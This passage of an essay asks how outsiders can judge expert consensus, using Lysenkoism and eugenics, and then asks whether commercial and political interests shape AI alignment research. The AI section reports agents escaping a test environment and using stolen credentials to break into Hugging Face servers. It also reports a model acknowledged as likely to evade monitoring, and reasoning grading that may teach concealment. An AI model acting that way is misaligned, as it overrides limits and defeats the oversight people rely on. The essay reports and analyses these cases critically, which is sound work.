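Since the early 2000s, some Russian writers have tried to restore Lysenko's reputation, often for patriotic reasons. In 2014 Pyotr Kononkov, a vegetable grower and former student of Lysenko, published *Two Worlds, Two Ideologies* with support from a Ministry of Culture programme. He wrote that Lysenko had saved the country from famine, and he called geneticists national traitors. He also credited Lysenko with an Orthodox Christian worldview, which was popular in Russia in 2014 but unlikely to have won him favour with Stalin.

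That year Lev Zhivotovsky, a statistician at the Russian Academy of Sciences' genetics institute, published *Unknown Lysenko*, which argues that the geneticists partly brought the events of 1948 on themselves. This has a little truth to it, since the geneticists had asked for debates and lobbied officials, but they did not have their opponents arrested or order textbooks destroyed. Borinskaya, who works at the same institute, and her colleagues accuse Zhivotovsky of ignoring facts and distorting quotations.

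Borinskaya and colleagues connect the revival of Lysenkoism to nostalgia for Stalin, anti-Western politics and the declining status of science in Russia. They also report that officials were trying at the same time to take over the main building and experimental farms of Vavilov's old plant institute. Geneticists and historians have responded with many critical articles. Newspapers have printed both sides, and the government has not made Lysenko's biology compulsory again.

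## How can an outsider tell whether expert agreement is good evidence?

A newspaper reader in 1920 could not check Davenport's pedigrees, and a Soviet farmer in 1948 could not check Lysenko's tomato grafts. Most people, including scientists in other fields, had to judge both theories mainly by how many experts endorsed them. This is usually sensible, because experts are more likely to endorse a true claim than a false one. But how much more likely varies enormously, and sometimes they are just as likely to endorse a claim if it is false.

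### How much agreement is worth

The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that experts endorse the claim if it is true divided by the probability that they endorse it if it is false. The odds on the claim after hearing from the experts are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If an expert would endorse 80% of the true claims in some field and 40% of the false ones, the ratio is 2, so one endorsement turns even odds into odds of 2 to 1. If ten such experts form their opinions separately and all endorse the claim, the ratio is 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, which makes a claim that started at even odds almost certain.

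If experts have to endorse a claim whether it is true or false, the probability that they endorse it is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is also 1. After August 1948, Soviet lecturers who wanted to keep their jobs had to teach Lysenko's doctrine whether or not it was true. Even a thousand such endorsements are not evidence for or against the doctrine, so an outsider has to look for other evidence.

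An expert's refusal to endorse a doctrine is informative even when endorsements are coerced. Suppose, hypothetically, that under threat 99% of experts would endorse a true doctrine and 95% would endorse a false one. Each endorsement then favours the doctrine being true by only 1.04 to 1, while each refusal favours it being false by 5 to 1, enough to cancel about 39 endorsements. Some people refuse out of stubbornness, but Rapoport's refusal to recant was probably better evidence about genetics than most of the speeches at the August session.

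Agreement between experts can also fail to add evidence when no one is coerced. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower will agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees only 80% of the time, if that rate is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. This might be because the second expert has done a separate experiment, or has listened to the first's reasons and looked hard for faults in them.

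Most experts are neither followers nor strangers. They share teachers, journals and data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, then n experts are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of n experts have correlation r, the experts are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 100 experts with r = 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance, a measure of typical error, by n. When the errors are correlated, they cancel out less, and averaging divides the variance only by the number the formula gives.

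| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No matter how large the group is, it never counts for more than 1/r experts, so a petition with 1,000 signatures may be hardly better evidence than one with 100.

The formula assumes that experts give numerical estimates, that they are all equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that their errors average out to zero. Scientists who accept or reject a theory do not fit these assumptions exactly, so the result is only a rough guide. The correlation must be between the experts' errors, not their opinions. Astronomers agree almost perfectly about the date of the next eclipse because they are all right, which does not make their agreement less valuable. If something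 biases a whole field in one direction, the errors do not average out to zero, and consulting more experts will not correct this.

Nobody has measured r for eugenicists, but their errors clearly spread through shared sources. Davenport's laws of "feeblemindedness" and Fisher's 1924 estimate both relied on Goddard's family histories, so anyone who counted Davenport and Fisher as two independent authorities was partly counting the same data twice.

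### What philosophers tell outsiders to look for

Outsiders cannot measure how correlated experts' errors are, so several philosophers have suggested signs that outsiders can observe. Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that we should trust a consensus when the best explanation for it is shared knowledge, rather than luck, a common bias or a wish to present a united front. He cites a 1956 report on atomic radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. Although nobody had threatened them, the geneticists who drafted it hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would take over the subject and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

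Miller proposes three conditions, which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- The experts are socially diverse, including in who pays them.
- The experts share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their claim.

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker had earlier suggested a simpler test, which was to trust a consensus if it was large, free of coercion and so mixed that no shared bias could explain it. His example of coercion was Soviet support for Lysenko. Miller replies that different biases can lead people to the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach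 was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies were selling antacids that patients had to keep taking. These influences had little to do with one another, but they all favoured the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge it, and later shared a Nobel Prize.

Varied evidence is also not enough by itself. In Miller's hypothetical example, population studies and chemical studies both find passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies paid for all of them. The funding would then explain the agreement better than the harmlessness of smoke would. Miller therefore wants smokers and non-smokers, and researchers with and without industry money, to have reached the same conclusion.

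In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Helen Longino argues that a scientific community needs public places for criticism, such as journals, and shared standards for judging it. Members must sometimes change their minds in response to criticism. They must also have roughly equal intellectual authority, so that rank or political power does not settle disputes.

Oreskes draws similar lessons from her historical cases in *Why Trust Science?* She advises readers to check whether experts really agree, whether they have used several methods, and whether they have dismissed good evidence because it did not come from their preferred method. She also wants the experts to differ in background and values, give dissenters a fair hearing, and be humble about what they might have wrong. She thinks Crichton failed to check whether a consensus existed.

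Some of this advice implies that dependence between experts isn't always bad. Miller points out that scientists who argue with one another or divide up the work on a large problem often reach better conclusions than scientists working alone. Discussion may make their remaining errors smaller but more correlated, and the formula for independent opinions accounts only for the correlation.

### Values and the "new demarcation problem"

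Oreskes and Longino both want scientists with different values to examine a theory, which implies that values can legitimately affect science. For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science held instead that moral and political values should not influence a scientist's judgement of a theory, a position now called the value-free ideal.

*Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem* (Resnik and Elliott, 2023) describes the main arguments against this ideal. In one of the most influential, Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how harmful it would be to be wrong. A claim that a drug is safe should need more evidence than a claim about Jupiter's atmosphere. Another argument is that many scientific terms, such as "health" and the more dangerous "unfit", contain value judgements.

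Lysenkoism is the standard objection to the view that values may affect which theories scientists accept. In *Far from Value-Free*, Chau (2015) calls it a "practically obligatory" example of how values should not influence science. If the view is right, it is not obvious what was wrong with preferring a theory because it seemed to serve socialism.

In *The Meaning of Science*, Lewens (2016) thinks people wrongly conclude from the Lysenko affair that good science contains no values and that serious bias needs a tyrant like Stalin. He describes the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd's study of research on female orgasm. In the 1980s two researchers argued that orgasm helps women conceive by making them lie still, since "the average individual" needs about five minutes of rest afterwards. Lloyd found that this figure was for men.

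Holman and Wilholt (2022), in *The new demarcation problem*, gave that name to the task of separating legitimate from illegitimate influences of values on science. The old demarcation problem was to separate science from pseudoscience. They sort proposed solutions into five groups, according to what is supposed to make an influence legitimate: having the right values, giving them the right role, achieving good effects, coordinating openly with other scientists and the public, or exposing values to enough criticism from other scientists.

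Asking whether scientists had the right values would not have helped an outsider much in judging Lysenkoism. Many of Lysenko's supporters wanted to feed the country and end class privilege, and they were sure that these were the right values. Haldane and Bernal, whose politics had helped them judge eugenics well, were slow to criticize Lysenko. Resnik and Elliott cite the persecution of Soviet geneticists as a warning about making science serve a political cause.

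Heather Douglas's solution works better for both cases. She argues that values may influence how much evidence scientists demand, but must never serve as evidence. Lysenko's supporters broke this rule when they rejected genes because genetics was "fascist". Eugenicists often accepted too little evidence. Sterilization is usually permanent, so by Rudner's argument they needed unusually strong evidence, yet Laughlin gave his opinion of Carrie Buck without meeting her.

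Resnik and Elliott object that values can distort research without serving as evidence, for example when a company designs its trials to favour its own product. They prefer to judge research by how well it follows norms such as honesty, rigour and openness, and to use rules and procedures to put those norms into practice. This helps outsiders, who can check whether researchers have published their data more easily than they can discover their motives.

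### How honest research can mislead

Information about funding is often easy to find and can be revealing. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Two groups of philosophers have used computer models to show that money can distort a body of evidence even if every researcher is honest.

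*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) opens with a disagreement among cardiologists around 1980 about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method, including Morganroth, who had held the same views before he took their money. These researchers published a great deal, and some wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

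In the model, 20 researchers repeatedly choose between giving no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. They share their results and update their beliefs rationally, but some use methods that make the drug look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of a current member, usually a productive one. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method raises the drug's apparent success rate by more than three percentage points.

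This funding made the researchers less likely to settle on the right answer, and more money made the problem worse. The company helped certain researchers produce more data and train more successors, without anyone changing their beliefs or methods to please it. A public agency that funded the most productive researchers did further harm, since some of them were productive only because of the company's support. The group did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in deciding whom to fund.

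The model also complicates the advice to look for a variety of methods. Variety protects against the faults of any single method, but it also lets a funder choose researchers whose methods suit it. When all the researchers in the model used the same method, the company had no such choice, and its money had no effect.

The ERO's history resembles this model. Davenport already believed in eugenics when Harriman began funding him, and her money allowed him to train field workers, many of whom took his methods to hospitals and asylums. But a simulation cannot show how common this process is, and in the heart-drug case many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

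*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a different tactic, which American tobacco companies used. In 1954 the companies' research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet that emphasized research favourable to smoking. Much of the research the industry promoted this way was genuine and independent.

The scientists in this model compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. They test whichever they think is better, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs. Policy-makers do no research but learn from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who passes on real results, but only the ones that happen to make the new treatment look worse.

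Small studies produce many such results. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26% of honest studies will find fewer than five successes. With 1,000 patients in each study, fewer than one in 1,000 will find a success rate below half.

In many runs, the scientists became more than 99% confident of the truth while the policy-makers became nearly certain of the opposite. The policy-makers did better when they listened to more scientists, when studies were larger and when the difference between the treatments was bigger. They often did worse when there were more scientists but they still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to choose from. A propagandist could also succeed by doing honest research and publishing only the favourable results, and did best by dividing the patients into the smallest possible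 studies.

The policy-makers wrongly treat the propagandist's results as a fair sample. A company that shares only favourable studies will probably have some to share whether its product is safe or dangerous, so their existence is almost no evidence of safety (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). An outsider should find out how many studies were done in total and how large they were. Lysenko's *Bulletin of Vernalization* was worse, because many of the farm reports he relied on were themselves unreliable.

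### The tests applied to eugenics and Lysenkoism

Suppose a careful observer had applied these tests to American eugenics in 1920 and to Soviet biology in late 1948:

| Test | Eugenics, 1920 | Soviet biology, late 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Can experts safely disagree? | Yes | No |
| Do several kinds of evidence agree? | Apparently: pedigrees, intelligence tests, birth rates | Apparently: grafts, converted wheat, farm reports |
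| Are the experts diverse? | In politics, but hardly in social class | In social class, but not in permitted opinions |
| Do they share standards and meanings? | No | Only because the state imposed them |
| Does criticism change minds? | Seldom | Only in Lysenko's favour |
| Who pays? | Mostly private donors with nothing to sell | The state |
| Have predictions come true? | Too early to tell | Not in careful trials |

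Checking for coercion would have exposed Lysenkoism but found no problem with eugenics. American geneticists who disliked Davenport's work were free to attack it, and most said little in public for reasons other than coercion. This check also depends on knowing what has happened. Many Japanese scientists had not heard about the August session, and a visitor to Moscow that spring would have found professors openly criticizing Lysenko.

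Miller asks only that different kinds of evidence appear to agree. He argues that scientists have several competing methods of weighing evidence, that none is best in every respect, and that all leave room for judgement, so reasonable people may disagree about whether the evidence really fits together. His test is therefore practical but easy to pass. Pedigrees, test scores and birth rates all seemed to support eugenics, but only if one assumed that low status was a sign of bad heredity, which was the point in dispute. Lysenko's grafts and wheat experiments came from his own group, and his yield figures came from frightened farm chairmen.

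An outsider who trusted a consensus because its supporters were diverse could have been misled in both cases, depending on the kind of diversity they looked for. Socialists and conservatives supported eugenics, as did Mendelians and some of their fiercest opponents, but almost none of these experts belonged to the groups that eugenicists wanted to stop from having children. Lysenko was a peasant's son with many supporters who worked on farms, and he could easily present the geneticists as a narrow educated elite. Comparing expert opinion across countries would have been a good test of Lysenkoism, which most Western geneticists rejected, but a poor test of eugenics, because eugenicists in several countries cited one another's laws as confirmation.

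It would have been more useful for an outsider to ask exactly what the experts agreed on. Davenport and Pearson both thought social failure was mostly hereditary but rejected each other's account of how heredity works. The biologists who signed the Eugenics Society's letter in 1927 also agreed on a policy but not on heredity. That question would have been less helpful in Moscow, where everyone had to use the same vocabulary.

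Longino's conditions describe the faults of both communities well, but an outsider would have seen only some of those faults. Heron published his attack on the ERO and *Science* printed Davenport's reply, which looked like healthy debate. Soviet geneticists had likewise debated Lysenko in public in 1936 and 1939. An observer would have had to follow the ERO's methods for years, or know what geneticists had privately told the president of the Carnegie Institution, to discover that criticism was having little effect.

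The usual check for conflicts of interest would also have missed a good deal, because the important interests were in careers, reputations and political survival, which rarely appear in a list of financial ties. Neither Harriman nor Carnegie stood to make money from pedigrees. The Soviet state paid both Lysenko and his opponents, so knowing who funded them would not have shown which side to believe.

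Goldman thinks experts' track records may be an outsider's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. For example, few people can predict whether an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it does. Lysenko promised results within two or three years, so his failures should have been obvious early. Konstantinov's yield data had already cast doubt on vernalization in 1935, but officials controlled which results the public heard about. Eugenicists' forecasts took much longer to test because they concerned future generations. The first American sterilization law was already forty years old when Scottish teachers gave the test that contradicted the forecast of declining intelligence.

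## Do developers' commercial interests shape AI alignment research?

AI companies pay for much of the research on whether their own products are safe, whereas the donors who paid for eugenic research had nothing to sell. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend and how to check whether they do. Much of it happens at developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a leading model takes more computing power than a university can afford, and developers usually keep their models' inner workings secret. Researchers therefore generally need a job at a developer, or its permission, to study the newest models closely. Developers also pay much better than universities.

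Commercial interests clearly affect which questions researchers study and what outsiders can check. Whether they also change researchers' conclusions is much less certain, because nobody seems to have tested it directly.

### Which questions get studied

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an AI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories, including alignment.

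Alignment was one of the two areas in which the companies' papers had the most influence, measured by citations. The other was testing, mostly of models not yet on the market. About 16% of the companies' papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities' papers.

Strauss and colleagues worry more about what happens once people are using a product. They searched titles and abstracts for eight risky uses and problems, and found them in only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of university papers. That gap is small, but it varies a lot by topic. The table gives four of the eight, with each group's count as a share of all its papers on generative AI:

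| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to false statements and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, and well under half as large a share to medical uses and misinformation. This is roughly what one would expect from commercial motives. But the two groups' shares were about equal in the third row, reward hacking, which is the closest to alignment because it means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. That row includes only six corporate papers, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

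Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives and partly on a philosophy that emphasizes unlikely but catastrophic risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly says that Anthropic has concentrated on distant catastrophes and neglected present harms, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Counting papers cannot separate the two motives, because a researcher who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone will study that risk first, regardless of who funds the work.

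Researchers' training and habits also affect what they study. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them in universities, and interviewed 17. Most agreed that the field needs more evidence about how AI affects people, but those with technical backgrounds tended to value studies of human subjects less. Respondents named a lack of time, money and participants as the main obstacles. Universities can therefore neglect AI's effects on people without any pressure from a company.

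Developers have a commercial reason to fund some alignment research. The field's best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. RLHF makes a model do more of what its users want, which also makes it easier to sell. Developers have less reason to pay for work that would only show they should delay a product.

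### Who has the data

Developers have records of how people use their systems and how those systems fail, but according to Strauss and colleagues, outside researchers generally cannot see conversation logs, safety incident reports or internal test results. When companies do work with academics, they typically limit what the academics can see and require approval before publication.

Even members of Congress have trouble getting such records. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of that month's cybersecurity incidents. On 2 September Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released them, although the company's reply did reveal serious security errors. OpenAI may have had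 good reasons to withhold the logs, since they can contain private data and information useful to other attackers. But without them, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account of its failure.

OpenAI also brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. This was much better than an internal inquiry, although OpenAI chose the investigator.

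Social media research shows what can go wrong when a company controls the data. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe a project in which academics studied the effects of Meta's platforms on the 2020 American election. Meta had to approve every experiment. During the study period, it also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not disclose when they published. The measures reduced the amount of such content, so the researchers did not observe the platform in its usual state.

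AI developers could likewise give testers a model that differs from the one customers use. In *Smokescreen* (2025), the journalist Laura Hiscott cites reports that Meta may have done this with a public ranking of AI models, submitting a specially tuned version that it did not release.

Audits are one remedy. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors with legal backing could ask for records that a university researcher would never see. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. An audit of safety practices might also not reveal which research a company chose not to publish.

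### What companies publish

A company can mislead outsiders by withholding unwelcome studies, even if everything it publishes is honest. Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens in alignment research. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser who left OpenAI in 2024, gave limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons. In the neighbouring field of AI ethics, Google wanted Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper about the dangers of large language models, and she lost her job there in 2020 in the dispute over it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

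Companies also withhold research to keep it from competitors. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the companies and universities in their sample published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. Research withheld for commercial reasons may include favorable findings about safety as well as unfavorable ones.

Developers do publish some findings that embarrass them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the failures that Anthropic described in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had trained a model directly on examples of misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which may teach a model to write reasoning that scores well and hides what it is doing.

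OpenAI made a similar admission about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In a letter to the company that month, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) noted that OpenAI had acknowledged Astra would be harder to monitor than earlier models and more likely to try to evade monitoring.

These disclosures are a strong argument against treating developers like the tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew for decades. They also show that employees can find serious problems in their employer's products and get the findings published. But Blumenthal then asked why OpenAI had released Astra anyway. Commercial pressure can still determine how a company responds to a risk it has honestly disclosed.

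### The OpenAI dismissals

Developers have sometimes made it costly for employees to speak freely. In 2024 it came out that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after a public outcry. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* describes the fallout, including a letter asking developers to let employees warn the public about dangers.

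A more serious dispute began in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and on 9 October the company defended the dismissals again.

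*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, gives both accounts. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

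Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared. Both accounts may be partly true, because a message to an evaluator can break a confidentiality rule and still be useful for safety. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, the company decides what counts as sensitive, which gives it considerable control over what its employees can tell an outside evaluator. The researchers also fear that the way OpenAI has talked about their dismissals will discourage their former colleagues from disagreeing openly.

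California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would probably not have helped much. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. But it protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, so a report to METR would not be covered. The law also defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. An employee who thinks a model is gradually becoming harder to monitor might struggle to show that the danger meets this definition. Extending the protection to confidential reports to approved evaluators would close the most obvious gap.

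Some researchers leave AI developers by choice. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. His announcement attracted wide attention of a kind that Soviet geneticists could not have hoped for. But each such departure leaves the remaining staff more united in their views, even though nobody has changed their mind. A survey of a developer's safety team would therefore tend to exaggerate how much well-informed people agree with the company's plans.

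### Ngo on motivated reasoning

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, thinks researchers often made the companies' case for them. In *What just happened?*, he says many alignment researchers wanted to advance alignment faster than AI's general capabilities. To judge whether a project would do this, they had to guess what would happen without it, and there are so many possible futures that a clever person can nearly always find one in which the project helps. Ngo argues that money, prestige and closeness to power led people towards guesses that justified building stronger models. Few of these arguments met public resistance, because colleagues were reluctant to accuse powerful people of bad faith.

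One of his examples is the "overhang" argument. Some researchers held that making certain kinds of progress early was safer, because doing so would use up the easy improvements and prevent a sudden jump later. They applied the argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness of AI. Each application relied on something else still limiting the pace of progress. If people speed up all of these at once, little is left to slow progress later.

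Ngo also points out that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic built larger language models and then applied RLHF to them, partly in the name of alignment. This produced the modern chatbot. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the company's first paper that it was "time to tackle alignment directly", but there was no general-purpose assistant to align until they built one. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

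Ngo includes himself in the criticism. He says that he joined OpenAI largely because of its prestige and closeness to power, and that he once downvoted an online post about the alignment community's failure to criticize AI companies, for fear of alienating OpenAI. He gains little from admitting this, which makes his account more credible, but it is one person's recollection, and some of the people he describes disagree. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Ngo replies that people preferred the answers of a small RLHF model to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger.

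What the researchers did can also be defended in good faith, because nobody can test whether a method makes a capable assistant behave well without having one. Ngo admits that he cannot tell which of Anthropic's authors believed this and which were rationalizing. Both groups would have acted alike, which also makes his theory hard to test. He suggests that people should say in advance which beliefs a decision depends on, and admit it if those beliefs turn out to be false. Anyone could then check whether a researcher's arguments changed with the evidence or only with the employer's plans.

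### The statement against Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were not ready. Its reason, quoted in the critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. This may well be true, but every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can give the same reason, and then none of them will pause. Without the promise, Anthropic might also continue development after its alignment researchers found a serious problem, because its competitors were continuing.

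Competition was also pushing developers to go public. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that in one fortnight in June, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown in AI development, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement, reproduced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also said Anthropic had weakened its safety policy in February and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

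The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Safety researchers signed alongside people who want AI built as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

This variety makes it unlikely that one shared bias explains all the signatures. But most signatories had probably not studied Anthropic's safety work in detail, so the signatures do not amount to 1,000 independent assessments. A few signatories also had commercial interests of their own. Thomas Wolf, for instance, co-founded Hugging Face, which benefits when companies release their models openly, something Anthropic does not do.

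Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record when trading opened, saying that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of it from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The remark did not address the specific charges. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion and brought in many new shareholders who may care more about profit than about Anthropic's mission.

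Less hostile critics have mixed views. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with principled stands that hurt its interests and with a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. The argument is mostly about how Anthropic behaves, so the company's alignment papers could be sound even if every charge in the statement were true.

### Does funding change the conclusions?

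The best test would compare the conclusions of company-funded and independent researchers who studied the same question. Medicine has many such comparisons, including the study of cancer drugs in which sponsored research was much less likely to reach unfavourable conclusions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite similar results for medical devices, passive smoking and sugar. Alignment research does not seem to have any such comparisons.

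Existing studies of AI research do not measure whether developers' commercial interests shape alignment work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may have made these papers more influential, or they may have funded researchers who were already doing influential work. The acknowledgements probably also miss much of the research that companies do themselves, since employees have little reason to list their employer as a funder.

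| Study | Does it cover alignment? | Does it test whether funding changes conclusions? |
|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | Yes, as one of eight categories | No, it counts topics and citations |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Only within AI research as a whole | No, it counts funding and citations |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Hardly, as most examples concern social media | Only by citing tests from other fields |
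| Bo and colleagues | As part of AI safety and ethics | No, it asks about methods and obstacles |

Bak-Coleman and colleagues do show how a study's design could tilt its conclusions. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there was no effect. The 2020 election project used the usual 5% limit and corrected for having tested many outcomes. It found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump slightly less often. For this result, that probability was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers did not count it as significant. It would have met the standard Meta had used for benefits. The stricter standard was better, but a company that applies it only to harms will find fewer of them.

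Anyone making a similar comparison in alignment would first have to decide which conclusions suit a developer. A drug company wants to hear that its drug is safe, and an AI developer wants to hear that its model is safe to release, but the developer may also gain from alarming results. Hiscott mentions the cynical view that companies emphasize the dangers of AI to present themselves as the only people who can manage them. Commercial bias could therefore push different alignment papers in opposite directions, and a count of favourable and unfavourable conclusions would miss it. It would be more informative to give a developer's team and an independent team the same model and question, and to have both publish their methods before they start.

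Hiscott recommends independent research institutes with no industry funding, which would give people who want to work on safety an alternative to the developers. Universities are only a partial alternative. She cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. That figure counts a single old grant the same as a current salary, so it exaggerates how many professors depend on the industry, but it suggests that a large majority have had some connection with it.

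Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest private donors to AI safety research, were both early investors in Anthropic. Funding alone would not give an independent institute access to unreleased models or internal logs. Without that access, its researchers would have to study older or weaker systems, and developers could reply that the results do not apply to their latest models.

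## Do governments and national rivalry shape AI alignment research?

Governments can shape research by choosing what to fund, controlling who may use a model or read a finding, and punishing people for their conclusions. The Soviet government did all of this to genetics. In AI safety, Britain and the United States have changed the missions of their public research institutes, while the United States and China have controlled which models companies may release. No government is publicly known to have punished an alignment researcher for a scientific result, although outsiders might not hear about such a case.

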